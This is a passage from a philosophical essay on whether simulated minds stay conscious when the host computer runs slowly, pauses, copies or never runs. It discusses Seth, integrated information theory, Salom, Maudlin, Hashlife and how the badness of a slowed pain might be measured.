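The series of ever slower computers adapted from Chalmers's argument therefore gives no reason to reject Seth's view, because he can answer that even the first computer produces no experience.

### How slowly a living thing could run

Seth's view does suggest a minimum speed, but for organisms. Suppose a cell suffers 1,000 units of damage a day and can repair 1,200. If its repairs run a thousand times slower while damage continues at the usual rate, it can mend only 1.2 units a day and soon dies. If cold or some other change slows the damage by the same factor, the cell survives. In general, with a repair rate r, a damage rate d and a slowdown factor σ, a living thing needs

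r ≥ d

If only repair slows down by a factor of σ, the creature needs r/σ ≥ d, where r is its rate of repair and d its rate of decay. This fails once σ is large enough. If decay slows by the same factor, the condition becomes r/σ ≥ d/σ, and the σ cancels. Seth's argument therefore doesn't show that a creature would lose consciousness just because all its chemistry ran a thousand times slower.

Some physical systems can't slow down in this way, because they depend on a force that stays the same. Seth describes one such system, the governor of a steam engine, though to make a different point. The cognitive scientist Tim van Gelder had earlier used it as an example of a device that controls something without computing. Two heavy balls hang on arms from a spindle that turns with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and close a valve, which reduces the flow of steam.

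In a governor with arms 30 centimetres long, gravity keeps the balls down until the spindle reaches about 55 turns a minute. An engine that ran a thousand times slower would therefore have no working governor. If consciousness depends on a process like this, a physical brain might stop being conscious if it slowed down. But a simulated governor works on a host of any speed, because the host calculates the pull of gravity at the same pace as everything else. Seth would deny that a simulated governor is good enough, even on the fastest host.

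### Simulated metabolism and the flow of experience

A sufficiently detailed simulation of the woman would include her metabolism. Her simulated cells would continually suffer damage and repair it in simulated time, even if a century of host time passed between two steps. A defender of slow simulations can therefore say that she does have to resist decay over time, although that time is simulated.

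Seth considers a similar reply about rain, that a simulated storm would feel wet to someone inside the simulation. He answers that this reply works only if computation is enough for experience. He is right that simulated metabolism can't prove the woman is conscious. But if simulated time counts, her cells have the timing that Seth says living things need. If it doesn't count, the reason is his general principle that simulating something doesn't produce it, and he could have used that principle without mentioning time.

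The host computer also has to resist decay. Seth acknowledges that keeping 1s as 1s and 0s as 0s takes a lot of energy, and a slow host has to do more of this work for each simulated second. But engineers would normally organise that work, whereas a cell produces and maintains itself, which biologists call autopoiesis. A faster processor wouldn't remove this difference.

The appeal to flow assumes that a flowing experience needs a flowing basis. But experiences don't generally share the properties of the processes behind them. For example, nothing in the brain has to turn red when someone sees a tomato. Experience might also come in separate frames, as Mogensen thinks possible. A film, which looks continuous but consists of still pictures, shows that separate pictures can cause an experience of flow. It doesn't show that a process made of separate steps can have such an experience, because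 the viewer's brain is active between the pictures.

Even if Seth is right about flow, he has given no reason to object to slowness. A glacier flows slowly, while a digital processor changes state in steps, however fast it runs. His argument would therefore rule out a fast digital computer but not a slow machine whose states changed smoothly.

Saad, in *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, asks why the special features of living things should matter to consciousness. Following a summary by the philosopher Leonard Dung, Saad takes Seth to argue that only living systems have a certain feature and that consciousness requires it. Seth offers several candidates, including autopoiesis, but Saad finds no reason in Seth's paper to think that any of them is necessary for consciousness. Saad quotes Matthias Michel's point that people keep breathing under general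 anaesthesia and that even yeast regulates itself in the way Seth's theory describes. Saad also reports Eric Schwitzgebel's reply to Seth that desktop computers arguably maintain themselves already.

Saad doesn't discuss the argument from time, but the criticism applies to it. An anaesthetised brain exists in continuous time and resists decay, just as a waking brain does. Consciousness could still need continuous time, just as human consciousness needs oxygen in the blood, which unconscious people also have. But the example shows that listing differences between brains and computers isn't enough. Seth would have to explain why this difference matters, and he says he has no knock-down argument that life is necessary for consciousness.

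### Integrated information and the length of a moment

Integrated information theory (IIT) also ties consciousness to physical processes instead of programs, but gives no special role to life. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, explain it in terms of a system's influence on itself. Its present state makes some past and future states more likely than others. Cutting the system into parts removes some of this influence, and the theory's measure, Φ (phi), is the amount removed by the cut that removes the least. If Φ is near zero, the system has no experience as a whole.

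Wiring can greatly affect Φ. Chandaria and colleagues show two networks, each with six units that can be on or off. One has mostly one-way connections and a Φ of 0.48 ibits (the theory's unit of measurement), while the other has many loops and a Φ of 11,452 ibits.

To calculate Φ, one also has to choose the stretch of time over which to measure influence. IIT makes this choice using its exclusion principle, under which a system is conscious only at the scale, in space and time, at which its integrated information is greatest (Kanai and Ma, 2026, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*).

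In a two-unit example of this, A and B copy each other's states at each tick of a clock. The rough comparison below leaves out most of the theory's mathematics and measures only how much better the whole system predicts its own future than the separate units do.

| Interval | What A's next state depends on | Does the link between A and B help to predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| A small fraction of a tick | Almost always A, which keeps its state | Hardly |
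| One tick | B | Yes, completely |
| Two ticks | A, which gets its old state back | No |

The two units work most as a whole over one tick. Now suppose every process in the system slows down, so that a tick takes a year instead of a millisecond. Over one tick, A still depends entirely on B. The same reasoning applies to any system in which everything slows by the same factor σ. The chances of going from one state to another over an interval στ are then what they used to be over τ, so

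Φ_slow(στ) = Φ_fast(τ)

The maximum value of Φ stays the same, but the interval at which it occurs gets longer. If a brain's integration peaked over a tenth of a second, it would peak over a century in a physical copy that took a thousand years to live through one second. IIT therefore gives no reason to think that slowness itself reduces consciousness.

Turning down a computer's clock is slightly different, because it doesn't slow everything equally. The transistors still switch in a tiny fraction of a second and then wait for the next tick. If integration were greatest at the scale of single switching events, the slower clock would change the pattern of activity as well as stretch it, and the formula doesn't cover that case.

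Defenders of IIT argue that simulations on ordinary computers would not be conscious, because the hardware has the wrong causal structure. Chandaria and colleagues describe a 2024 example from Graham Findlay and colleagues, in which a network of four units connected in loops has a Φ of 391.25 ibits. A computer of 117 units produces exactly the same outputs, but its Φ is below 6 ibits. Ordinary processors fetch and carry out instructions one after another, so their causal structure is simple and has little feedback, and a faster clock would not change that structure.

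David Chalmers publicly asked whether the simulated network could have a higher Φ than the chips. The answer, as Campero and colleagues report it, is that Φ stays low at every level of description, because everything the simulated network does has to pass through components such as the serial processor. Salom made a similar complaint about the Turing machine on the beach.

Chandaria and colleagues point out that the computer in Findlay's example matches the network's outputs but uses a different algorithm. The example therefore counts most directly against the view that only outputs matter. A functionalist who thinks the algorithm matters too could agree that the two systems differ in consciousness. Such a functionalist would still have a deeper disagreement with IIT, which implies that even the same algorithm can come with very different amounts of consciousness on differently wired machines.

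IIT thus denies that Salom's computer would be conscious, but it allows for very slow minds. The theory implies that hardware with the brain's own pattern of causes and effects would be conscious. Slowing all of that hardware down a billionfold would not reduce its Φ.

### Electromagnetic fields and analogue timing

When many neurons fire together, their electric and magnetic fields combine. The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden thinks consciousness is information held together in the brain's overall field, which also affects when neurons fire. According to Campero and colleagues, he predicts that machines based on conventional computing will never be conscious. Engineers design such machines to suppress stray fields, and a program that simulates a brain's field only stores numbers for its strength, which don't become a field if the computer updates them faster.

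Physically slowing a brain down would weaken its electric field. When charged particles cross a neuron's membrane, they produce a small voltage in the surrounding fluid. If the same charge takes a thousand times longer to cross, the current is a thousand times weaker, and one millivolt becomes one microvolt. The field might then be too weak to affect other neurons. A fluid with a thousand times the electrical resistance could compensate, so the slowed brain might still be conscious. Still, on field theories, the speed of a physical process could matter to consciousness without the required speed being arbitrary.

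Other theories appeal to different physical events. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff think each conscious moment comes from the collapse of a quantum state inside neurons, which ordinary chips don't produce at any speed. Ned Block suspects that the chemical signals between neurons might be essential. Chandaria and colleagues report his evidence from comb jellies, which have an almost entirely electrical nervous system at one stage of life and are not strong candidates for consciousness. The animals that are strong candidates use chemical signals between neurons. This evidence is suggestive at best, since comb jellies differ from those animals in many other ways. It also concerns the kind of signal, not its speed.

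Brains also use timing to encode information. Campero and colleagues give the example of smell, where the exact moment a neuron fires may carry information that its average firing rate doesn't. A digital simulation can store that moment as a number. This would be enough if the brain's analogue methods, which use smoothly varying physical quantities, are just its way of carrying out some function, but not if consciousness needs a physical quantity that actually varies.

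If it does, digital computers can't host conscious beings at any speed. An analogue machine could still run slowly, as long as all its time intervals were lengthened in the same proportion, though it might be difficult to build. Seth describes how the researcher Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure chips for various tasks. Some of the resulting circuits worked only at certain room temperatures, and others depended on where their parts were relative to the power supply. A circuit that depends on such incidental conditions would be poorly suited to a calculation lasting a thousand years.

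### What a slow host might lack

Kanai and Ma defend the possibility of simulated consciousness against all these theories. They concede that a simulation of water doesn't wet the computer and that describing a brain doesn't create a mind. But they argue that a physical machine might not only describe a brain but also share its internal organisation, so that changing one part affects the others as it would in the brain. If consciousness depends on that organisation, such a machine would be conscious too.

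They illustrate the idea with two stored bits, x and y, and an input, u. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if the old x and u differ, or 0 if they are the same. Suppose x is 0, y is 1 and the input stays at 0. After one step x is 1 and y is 0, and after another they have changed back. If an engineer instead forces y to be 0 at the start, x will be 0 after one step. A machine with this organisation has to respond correctly to such interference, as well as produce the right sequence when left alone.

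The example doesn't specify how long a step takes. A machine that took a year over each step would respond to the engineer in the same way, only later. The mathematics in the paper covers only systems that change in separate steps, and Kanai and Ma say that extending it to continuous time raises further questions. A critic of slow minds could use their remark that many bizarre systems of the kind Block imagined, such as a population acting as one brain, lack the brain's "temporal density". But they don't say how much density is enough or which clock should be used to measure it.

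They answer Seth that if metabolism or continuous time is essential to consciousness, it is part of the organisation that a simulation has to reproduce, and Seth has to explain what it contributes. They reply to defenders of IIT that treating a computer's hardware components as the basic units is already a choice made by an outside observer. They also question IIT's exclusion postulate, which says that a system can be conscious at only one scale. Without it, a simulated brain might have experiences at its own scale, whatever the processor's Φ at a finer one. They admit that they haven't shown exclusion to be false.

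Kanai and Ma acknowledge that their main theorem proves little. If consciousness depends only on a certain organisation, it follows almost immediately that two systems with that organisation are alike in consciousness. The theorem is useful because opponents must then name what a simulation lacks. Someone who accepts that a simulation is conscious on a fast host but not on a slow one can point only to how long the process takes, since both hosts go through the same states in the same order and respond to interference in the same way.

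### Which theories blame slowness

Chandaria, Seth and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about machine consciousness to the different levels at which people describe a system. They distinguish five: outward behaviour, computation, physical cause and effect, the organism, and the organism with its surroundings. Speed matters differently at each level. An outside observer can easily see that a system behaves slowly. The definition of a computation doesn't include its speed. A pattern of cause and effect keeps its structure if everything slows equally. An organism dies if repair falls behind damage. At the widest level, a being has to keep up with its surroundings, which it can still do if they slow down with it.

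Campero and colleagues classify objections to digital consciousness by strength. Degree 1 objections, the weakest, are against the usual account of computation but don't rule out a conscious digital machine. Degree 2 objections concern serious practical obstacles, and degree 3 objections imply that digital consciousness is impossible. The objection from physical time is degree 1. If it is right, we need an "enriched" idea of computation that includes timing, which a digital machine could satisfy by running at the right speed. IIT, field theories and the demand for analogue processing are all degree 3.

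They discuss Seth's view under biological complexity, at degree 2. That seems too mild for his essay, which suggests that consciousness may well be impossible for silicon-based digital computers. His argument from time also differs from their objection from physical time, because a faster processor could overcome their objection but not his argument.

The classification is reassuring for people who hope to build conscious computers, but it gives less support to Salom's claim. If consciousness requires the right computation to take the right amount of host time, a computer that needs a thousand years to simulate each second is too slow to meet the requirement, and one that runs too fast might also fail to meet it. If the timing only has to be right by simulated clocks, the slow computer meets the requirement. Anyone who wants to exclude the slow computer therefore has to explain why host time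 is what matters.

These theories are hard for a functionalist to use to explain why a computer's speed would matter to consciousness. If a brain slowed down, its field might fade or its cells might die, but a digital computer has no such field or cells even at full speed. The theories that make the brain's own pace important would therefore rule out consciousness on a fast computer as well as a slow one. A functionalist who thinks a fast computer can host consciousness needs another reason to care about its speed. Without one, the required speed looks as arbitrary as Chalmers suspected.

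The table shows what each view implies for a simulation that is otherwise as good as a digital computer can make it.

| View | Slow digital host | Fast digital host | Any digital hosting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism, usual definition | Conscious | Conscious | Yes |
| Functionalism with timing set by simulated clocks | Conscious | Conscious | Yes |
| Functionalism with timing set by host clocks | Not conscious | Conscious at the right speed, perhaps not above it | Yes |
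| Kanai and Ma | Conscious if it has the right organisation and pace isn't part of it | Conscious if it has the right organisation | Possibly |
| Seth | Probably not conscious | Probably not conscious | Probably not; the machine would have to be alive in some sense |
| Integrated information theory | Little or no consciousness | Little or no consciousness | Not on ordinary processors; other wiring could work at any speed |
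| Electromagnetic field theories | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not on conventional hardware |
| Analogue processing is necessary | Not conscious | Not conscious | No |
| Penrose and Hameroff's quantum theory | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not on ordinary chips |

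## Pauses, recordings and computations that are never run

If a computer can take a thousand years to simulate one second, it may seem that it need not run at all. Salom comes close to this conclusion, first slowing the computer down and then arguing that copying out a record of the simulation would produce as much experience as computing it. Other writers suggest that the record need only exist, or even that nobody needs to write it.

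### A pause of a thousand years

Campero and colleagues quote two questions that one of them, Derek Shiller, asked in an earlier draft. Suppose someone pauses a computation in the middle of an experience and resumes it 1,000 years later. Does the experience stretch over the whole interval, or does the subject feel nothing until the computer starts again? And if a computer's clock ticks once every 1,000 years, do its experiences come and go?

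The simulated woman's memories can't settle these questions, because they will be the same whatever happens during the pause. The answer depends on what produces her experience. If a stored state is enough, a pause in the middle of a toothache fills a thousand years of host time with toothache, although she remembers only a moment of it. A paused computer's memory is very like one row of symbols in the machine in the sand. Salom considers the idea that each row supports an android frozen in a single instant, and calls it "somewhat ridiculous".

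Functionalists have good reason to say that a simulated person feels nothing while the computer is paused, because a computation is a series of state changes and a paused computer makes none. Salom's third theorem, that experience keeps pace with the physical process producing it, implies the same.

The computer that ticks once every thousand years is a harder case, because it spends almost all its time waiting. Suppose each tick advances the simulation by a tenth of a millisecond and the circuits take a microsecond to switch. One simulated second takes ten thousand ticks, or ten million years, and the circuits switch for a total of a hundredth of a second. If experience occurs only while they are switching, it lasts a microsecond at a time, at intervals of a thousand years.

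Ordinary processors also wait between ticks, though for much less time, so any objection based on flickering applies to them as well as to slow computers. A tenth of a millisecond is probably too short to contain an experience. If a twinge of pain takes a thousand steps, the pain belongs to the whole sequence, and it makes no sense to ask what the woman feels during one step.

Two people playing chess by post may spend a few minutes moving pieces in a game that lasts three years. We can say that the game continues between letters or that it stops and starts, and the moves are the same either way. Similarly, a functionalist can say that the order and content of the woman's experiences are the same whether we describe them as continuing through a pause or as stopping and starting.

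### Computers that take turns

A computer may pause one computation to work on another. In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, Shiller (2025) describes how the clusters of processors that run large language models, the programs behind chatbots, often interweave the calculations for many replies. If the calculation for one reply would be conscious when run alone, it is unclear what to say about the interwoven calculations. Shiller draws on debates about personal identity to suggest that a cluster could host many minds, or at most one. He considers both answers coherent and sees no clear way to choose between them. Campero and colleagues add that the experiences might merge into an incoherent blend, or that a single subject might have slices of different experiences in turn.

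Suppose a computer runs two closed simulations, one containing Ann and the other Ben, and alternates between them after every step. Each person's next state depends only on that person's present state, so each of Ben's steps is just a pause for Ann. If a pause leaves her experience intact, it is hard to see why it should matter what the processor does during the pause.

We get two minds here if we count them by following chains of cause and effect from state to state. Someone who counts persisting physical things may find only one candidate, the computer. Functionalists have more reason to follow the chains, because they think a mind depends on a pattern of causes and not on which machine contains it. The answer would be less clear if the program sometimes used Ann's data to calculate Ben's next state.

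### From computing to copying

Salom's argument about copying uses the version of the beach machine that never erases anything. On each new row, the head writes the new state of the tape along with its own position and internal state. The rows in the sand therefore form a complete log of the life of Data, the android who hurts his finger.

The log makes it harder to say what Data feels at a given moment. The newest row represents him in pain, while a row a few million lines up represents him as content. It seems natural to say that he feels what the newest row represents, because the head is working there. But suppose someone resets the head and puts it back at the top without erasing anything. The head repeats all its old motions, pressing each X and O where the same mark already exists, so the sand doesn't change.

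Salom finds it hard to believe that Data's experiences happen again, because the head clicks and turns without affecting anything. Salom asks why, if that were enough, a blind man wouldn't bring Data to life by running his fingers over the rows. The alternative is that moving the sand is essential, so Data's life resumes only when the head reaches fresh sand.

The idle head is less absurd than Salom suggests. Computers constantly write values that are already there. If a synapse's strength doesn't change between two steps, a program may store the same number again, and nobody thinks this interrupts the simulation. The head also differs from the blind man because, if someone changed a symbol, it would write something different on the next row, while he would only feel a different shape. Still, it is odd to make Data's pain depend on what a piece of wood would have done if a symbol had been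 different.

Salom next has the machine run the same program again on fresh sand. Call the rows of the first run A1, A2, A3 and so on, and the rows of the second run B1, B2, B3 and so on. By Salom's fourth theorem, identical physical processes produce identical experiences, so Data has his experiences again during the second run. Salom then alters the head in stages:

1. The head computes each B row from the B row before it, as usual.
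2. The head computes each B row from the corresponding A row instead. To write B8, for example, it reads A7, which contains the same symbols as B7.
3. Before computing a symbol of B8, the head also looks at the finished row A8 and gets the matching stamp ready. The computation then selects the same stamp, so this extra step changes nothing.
4. Someone breaks the part that lets the computation select a stamp. The right stamp is already in place, so the head still writes the right symbol.
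5. Someone removes the computing parts, which no longer affect the sand. The head now simply copies A8 onto B8.

Salom finds no stage at which Data's experience could disappear, and concludes that copying the log produces as much experience as computing it. Anyone could replace the log's symbols with digits, join its rows into a single enormous number, and write that number on any surface. From this Salom derives Theorem 7, that a brain that works by classical physics has no greater power to produce experience than the writing of a certain sequence of digits.

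### What the copy lacks

The argument is weakest at stage 2, where the head starts reading the A rows. Until then, each state in the second run causes the next. Afterwards, scrambling B7 would not affect B8. Only the head's position and internal state still carry over between steps, and one of the heads Salom mentions has just 18 internal states, or a little over four bits. Salom defends stage 4 by saying that only cause and effect can matter in classical physics. By that standard, stage 2 matters a great deal, because it cuts nearly all the causal links between successive moments of Data's second life.

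Salom gives another version of the argument, using a device too simple to have any internal states. The device follows Rule 110, a pattern-making rule that can carry out any computation. It reads three neighbouring symbols, each an X or an O, and writes one symbol below the middle one. If X is written as 1 and O as 0, the device writes 0 below 111, 100 and 000, and 1 below the other five combinations. Changing three of these eight outputs turns it into a copier that always repeats the middle symbol (Rule 204). Salom argues that such a small mechanical difference can't determine whether Data feels pain.

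But the difference also affects how the rows depend on one another. In the example below, someone changes one symbol in the second row of the second run. The device treats any place beyond the edges as 0.

| Row | First run | Second run, computing | Second run, copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00010 | 00010 | 00010 |
| 2 | 00110 | 00100 (changed by hand) | 00100 (changed by hand) |
| 3 | 01110 | 01100 | 01110 |
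| 4 | 11010 | 11100 | 11010 |

The computing device carries the change into the later rows, while the copying device returns to the old pattern at once. If the changed symbol had belonged to a simulated door, a computed Data could have reacted to the change, but a copied Data would have gone on as if the door had not moved.

Functionalists usually say that a system carries out a computation only if each of its states causes the next and if different states or inputs would have led to different results. Campero and colleagues give the example of multiplication. A machine that shows 9 when someone enters 3 and 3 isn't multiplying unless it would also answer correctly for other numbers. A closed simulation has no inputs, so the second requirement concerns what would have followed from a different starting state, or from interference like the change in the table.

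Functionalists need some such requirement anyway. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that a rock passes through a long series of physical states, which someone could label to match the steps of any computation. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, David Chalmers discusses the thesis that the right computational structure is enough for a mind. On that thesis, if Putnam's labels gave a rock that structure, every rock would have every possible mind. Chalmers replies that a rock with suitable labels still lacks the right causes and alternatives, and the same is true of the copying head.

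Salom describes several strange results of assuming that copying produces pain. Suppose someone writes the long number in reflective ink and switches on a lamp to the left of the first digit. The light reaches the digits in order, and their reflections copy the number into a series of signals. Each flicker of the lamp would then make Data relive his hour. A slight change in the lamp's colour might do the same, so the number of times he hurt his finger would depend on how small a change someone chose to count.

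Counting experiences is also difficult when nothing is being copied. Campero and colleagues describe a case from Nick Bostrom in which someone gradually inserts insulation into a computer's wires until there are two computers running the same program. Functionalism implies that there are now two experiences, and Bostrom argues that similar tricks could produce a fraction of one. The lamp example therefore doesn't show by itself that copying is different from computing.

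### Maudlin and the unused parts

In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) argues that a requirement about what would have happened causes problems, because three plausible claims contradict one another. The argument doesn't rely on the oddness of sand or water pipes. Maudlin finds it just as hard to understand how impulses in neurons could produce a toothache, and thinks such intuitions deserve no weight.

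- The right computation is sufficient: any machine that runs a certain program on a certain tape will have a given experience while it runs.
- Computation is necessary: nothing can have the experience without carrying out some nontrivial computation.
- Experience depends on present activity: what someone feels during a period depends only on the physical activity during that period. Maudlin calls this the supervenience thesis. It implies that placing an inert object nearby, with no effect on the system, can't start or stop a pain.

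Maudlin's machine, Olympia, does very little during one particular run but has spare parts that would take over if anything went differently. An engineer could build something similar on Salom's beach by placing a standby computing head next to each row, with a feeler that checks the row against the log. If a row differed from the log, the feeler would release the standby head, which would continue the computation from there. The copying head, standby heads and feelers together would therefore respond correctly to any change.

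In the actual run, every row matches and no standby head moves. Now the engineer jams all the standby heads with wedges. The sand and the copying head move as before, but the machine can no longer respond correctly to a change. If that ability made it conscious, the wedges have ended Data's pain without affecting any of the moving parts, which is impossible under the supervenience thesis.

A functionalist can answer that the machine wasn't computing Data's life even before the engineer added the wedges, because each row came from the log and not from the row above. On this view, the states must actually cause one another, but alternatives that never arise don't matter. In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle says Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations, and concludes that a computational theory of consciousness is still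 possible. This may help the functionalist, because if experience depends on the actual computation, unused parts may not matter. But many philosophers define a cause as something that makes a difference to what happens next, so whether the states cause one another may still depend on the alternatives.

Another response is to reject the supervenience thesis and accept that unused parts can matter to experience. Campero and colleagues point out that integrated information theory already does this, and add that a zero in a machine-learning model carries information, as does an artificial neuron that isn't firing. A jammed head is also physically different from a free one right now, even if neither moves, so the functionalist need not say that experience depends on events in some other possible world.

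Anaesthesia gives some reason to doubt that unused parts of a system matter for consciousness. Discussing Maudlin's argument in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, Klein (2019) notes that nobody fully understands how inhaled anaesthetics work, especially since even xenon, a chemically inert gas, can remove consciousness. According to Campero and colleagues, Klein assumes that anaesthetics prevent events that would otherwise have occurred. A drug that disabled only neurons that were going to stay silent anyway would leave the brain's activity unchanged, and it is hard to believe that such a drug would make anyone unconscious.

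Klein also points out that Maudlin doesn't need Putnam's claim about rocks. Maudlin accepts that requirements about what a system would have done in other circumstances are enough to stop a rock from computing everything. The functionalist therefore can't answer him by adding those requirements, because they cause the difficulty. But Klein says that Maudlin attacks a narrow form of the theory, on which some Turing machine can be conscious. A functionalist could insist that a mind needs many parts working at once, as a brain has. This would rule out the machine on the beach, but not a parallel computer that takes a thousand years over each step. Maudlin might not accept this reply either, because he thinks the same argument works for other kinds of computing machine.

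### Looking up the answer

Maudlin assumes that a mind depends partly on how the brain gets from input to output, because otherwise any machine with the right responses would have a mind. Suppose a lookup table stored the woman's replies for every conversation a visitor might have with her. If the visitor could choose from a thousand remarks at each turn, a table for ten turns would need 10^30 entries. It would have the right reply to every possible remark, including those the visitor never makes, but nothing in it would work out what to say. The programmers might have had to simulate her in all those conversations to fill the table, and if so, any experiences could have happened then.

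In a closed simulation, a table that gives the woman's state at each step is the same as Salom's log. A far larger table could list the successor of every possible state. The machine would then use each state to find the next, so each state would help cause the one after it, and the machine would also have found the correct successor if the state had been different. But it would look up the state of her whole brain as a single address, so her simulated neurons would never affect one another separately. Functionalists who think the organisation of a system's parts matters can refuse to call this a mind.

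They can't object to all lookup tables, because the Rule 110 device is one, with eight entries. It differs from the giant table in how much it looks up at once. Hashlife, a program that runs the Game of Life very quickly, looks up an amount between the two. In *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, Regehr asks whether a self-aware creature could live in Hashlife.

Hashlife relies on the fact that nothing in the Game of Life can spread faster than one cell per step. In a square 1,024 cells wide, nothing from outside can reach the central 512 by 512 cells within 256 steps, so the program can work out what happens there during those steps from the square alone. It breaks the problem into smaller squares, combines the results and stores the answer. When the same square appears again anywhere on the grid, the program looks up the answer and jumps ahead 256 steps. Different parts of the grid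 may have reached different times, so the computer may hold no complete state of the world at any single moment.

Regehr argues that creatures on the grid could not feel these jumps, because the rules of their world stay the same. He then considers a universe that provably winds down to a known final state. A program could replace its first state with its last in a single step. He thinks this differs from Hashlife only in degree.

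Another difference is that Hashlife has to compute an answer from smaller pieces before it can look it up, whereas someone could prove that a universe ends up cold and empty without learning anything about the people who lived in it. One of Regehr's readers similarly says that a program that skips to the end gives us no way to find out what happened in between. A brain and its surroundings would hardly ever return to exactly the same large pattern, so Hashlife would mostly reuse results for small patches of a mind, not whole days of a life. Regehr considers the suggestion that such effects are too small to matter, but doesn't accept it.

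Regehr also describes Time Warp, a method that can compute parts of a life more than once. Several processors share a simulation, and some run ahead of others. If a late message shows that a processor's results are wrong, the processor returns to an earlier state and recomputes from there. A simulated woman might break her arm, be returned to her state at breakfast, and break it again, remembering only the second accident. She could also die and then be restored to an earlier state in which she is alive. Under Salom's third theorem, later events can't undo an experience that a computation has already produced, so the discarded accident would have hurt as much as the one she remembers.

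### Histories that nobody computes

*Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* starts with a computer that simulates a mind and records every state. The computer then replays the recording by loading each state into memory at the original pace. The post tentatively accepts that the replayed mind is conscious, because the memory goes through the same states. But a disk also stores bits, so it isn't clear why the states need to be loaded into memory. And if a complete recording on a disk is conscious, the same reasoning suggests it would still be conscious if each moment were put on a separate disk and the disks were sent to different galaxies. The author can't believe this but isn't sure where the reasoning went wrong.

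A functionalist can object at the first replay, because it has the same sequence of states as the simulation but no state in it causes the next. The post suggests also recording the computer's transistors, so that a larger machine can replay the calculation in full detail. This would make a better recording, but one transistor's recorded state still wouldn't cause another's.

In his novel *Permutation City* (1994), Greg Egan imagines what might follow if these causes didn't matter. Paul Durham experiments on digital copies of himself and becomes convinced that physics and mathematics are the same thing. Under his "dust theory", every mathematically possible world exists, even if its moments are scattered across ours. Durham runs a simulated universe for a minute or two and deletes it, expecting its inhabitants to live on, and in the novel they do.

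The physicist Max Tegmark holds a similar view about what exists. In *The Mathematical Universe*, he suggests that a computer need only describe a universe's history, without computing it step by step. If every mathematical structure already exists physically, even the description isn't needed. Regehr prefers this view to the other explanations and describes simulations as windows into worlds that exist anyway. Salom's condition that the computer have enough memory would then matter no more than the computer's speed. One reader objects that if someone punches you, you can't tell whether that punch hurt from the fact that every possible painful punch exists.

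Kochanski similarly concludes that running a program that simulates a universe makes no difference to the inhabitants. In 2004, Kochanski added two 80-digit numbers produced by tossing coins. The answer would have been the same if nobody had ever added them. Each step of a program is also a calculation, so the state of the simulated universe after ten million steps is the same whether or not anyone runs the program.

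The arithmetic shows only what the program would produce. Similarly, a cup dropped from 80 centimetres would take about 0.4 seconds to land, but that fact doesn't break a cup that nobody drops. Kochanski must also assume that a truth about a calculation is enough for someone to have an experience. Yet one of his own premises is that consciousness arises from physical, chemical and biological processes, and a program that nobody runs involves no such processes.

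Kochanski finds the outcome uncomfortable too. If every possible world exists, then whenever you make a choice, someone exactly like you up to that moment makes the opposite choice, and it is hard to see what difference yours makes. He suggests that some worlds must therefore have a kind of existence that most simulations lack.

### A whole life at one instant

In all these cases, one state no longer causes the next. *Computationalism and subjective time* (Pruss, 2024) describes a case that keeps the causation but removes the time between states. Imagine a world with a tall stack of flat grids. Each grid instantly causes the one above it to take on a pattern, following the rules of the Game of Life. The particles that make up the patterns then vanish. Since the Game of Life can carry out any computation, functionalism implies that the stack could contain a whole conscious life at a single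 instant, with breakfast many layers below dinner.

The slowdown factor here is zero, because seventy simulated years take no host time. Nobody could build the stack, because causes in our world take time to act, but it tests whether functionalism requires time to pass. Pruss says a functionalist could add a rule that a mind's computations must follow the direction of time, but he considers this ad hoc. He thinks it is better to accept that the order of someone's experiences need not match anything in external time.

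A critic such as Seth could take this as a reason to reject functionalism. But even someone who accepts Pruss's conclusion doesn't have to think that a log written in the sand is conscious. When the computation runs, each grid causes the next, and a different pattern would have caused a different next grid. The rows of a finished log don't affect one another in this way.

### Why "any speed" doesn't mean "no running"

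By Lemma 2, a closed simulation can be as slow as you like. If a host completes r steps a year, it reaches step k after k/r years. At one step every million years, the simulated cup's 404-step fall takes 404 million years. If r is zero, the cup never falls. A statement can be true of every speed above zero but not of zero itself, just as every positive number has a reciprocal but zero doesn't.

Functionalists also have a principled reason to treat a speed of zero differently from a slow speed. They ignore speed because fast and slow hosts go through the same chain of causes, and a host that never takes a step has no such chain. Extending their view to a speed of zero requires additional premises, which differ from case to case.

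| Case | What is missing | Premise needed for the case to involve experience |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or paused host | A particular speed | The order and causes of states matter, but their pace doesn't |
| Pruss's stack | Any passage of time | Causes and effects need not occur at different times |
| Copying head or replayed recording | Causes linking each state to the next | The right states in the right order are enough |
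| Finished log or recording on a disk | Any change of state | Stored states are enough, even if nothing happens to them |
| Program that nobody runs | Any physical record | The existence of a mathematical structure, or the truth of a calculation, is enough |

Theorem 7 therefore depends on the premise that it doesn't matter what causes each state, provided the right states occur in the right order. Salom introduces this premise at stage 2, arguing that two rows containing the same symbols are interchangeable. A functionalist who rejects it can accept Lemma 2 and deny that writing out a number hurts anyone, but must then answer Maudlin by explaining how causes matter and whether unused parts do. If someone accepts the premise, it is hard to see why the head should have to copy the log again, since the rows are already in order in the sand.

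## How long a slowed pain lasts

Suppose the simulated woman's tooth hurts for one second by her own clock, and the host computer takes a thousand years to simulate that second. A computational functionalist will say she is in pain, but this doesn't settle whether she suffers for one second or a thousand years.

Let the pain have a constant intensity i, and let its badness be intensity multiplied by duration. If it lasts t seconds of simulated time and the slowdown factor is σ, then:

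badness by her clock = i × t

badness by outside clocks = i × σt

The badness of a pain can be measured in ordinary seconds of toothache. If a host takes a thousand years to compute one second of her toothache, the badness is 1 by her clock and 3.2 × 10^10 by outside clocks. The larger figure is as bad as fourteen people having toothache without a break for seventy years each. If a host instead computes a thousand years of her toothache in one second, the badness is 3.2 × 10^10 by her clock and 1 by outside clocks.

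Slowing down a whole life stretches its pleasures as much as its pains, so a good life stays good by either measure. If the host changes speed during the life, the two measures can also differ on whether the life is good. Suppose the host runs seventy contented years of her life in real time and slows down only for the one second of toothache. If her contentment is as intense as the pain, then by her clock she has one bad second in a happy life, but by outside clocks the pain outweighs the contentment fourteen to one. The slowdown doesn't change her memories or her opinion of her life.

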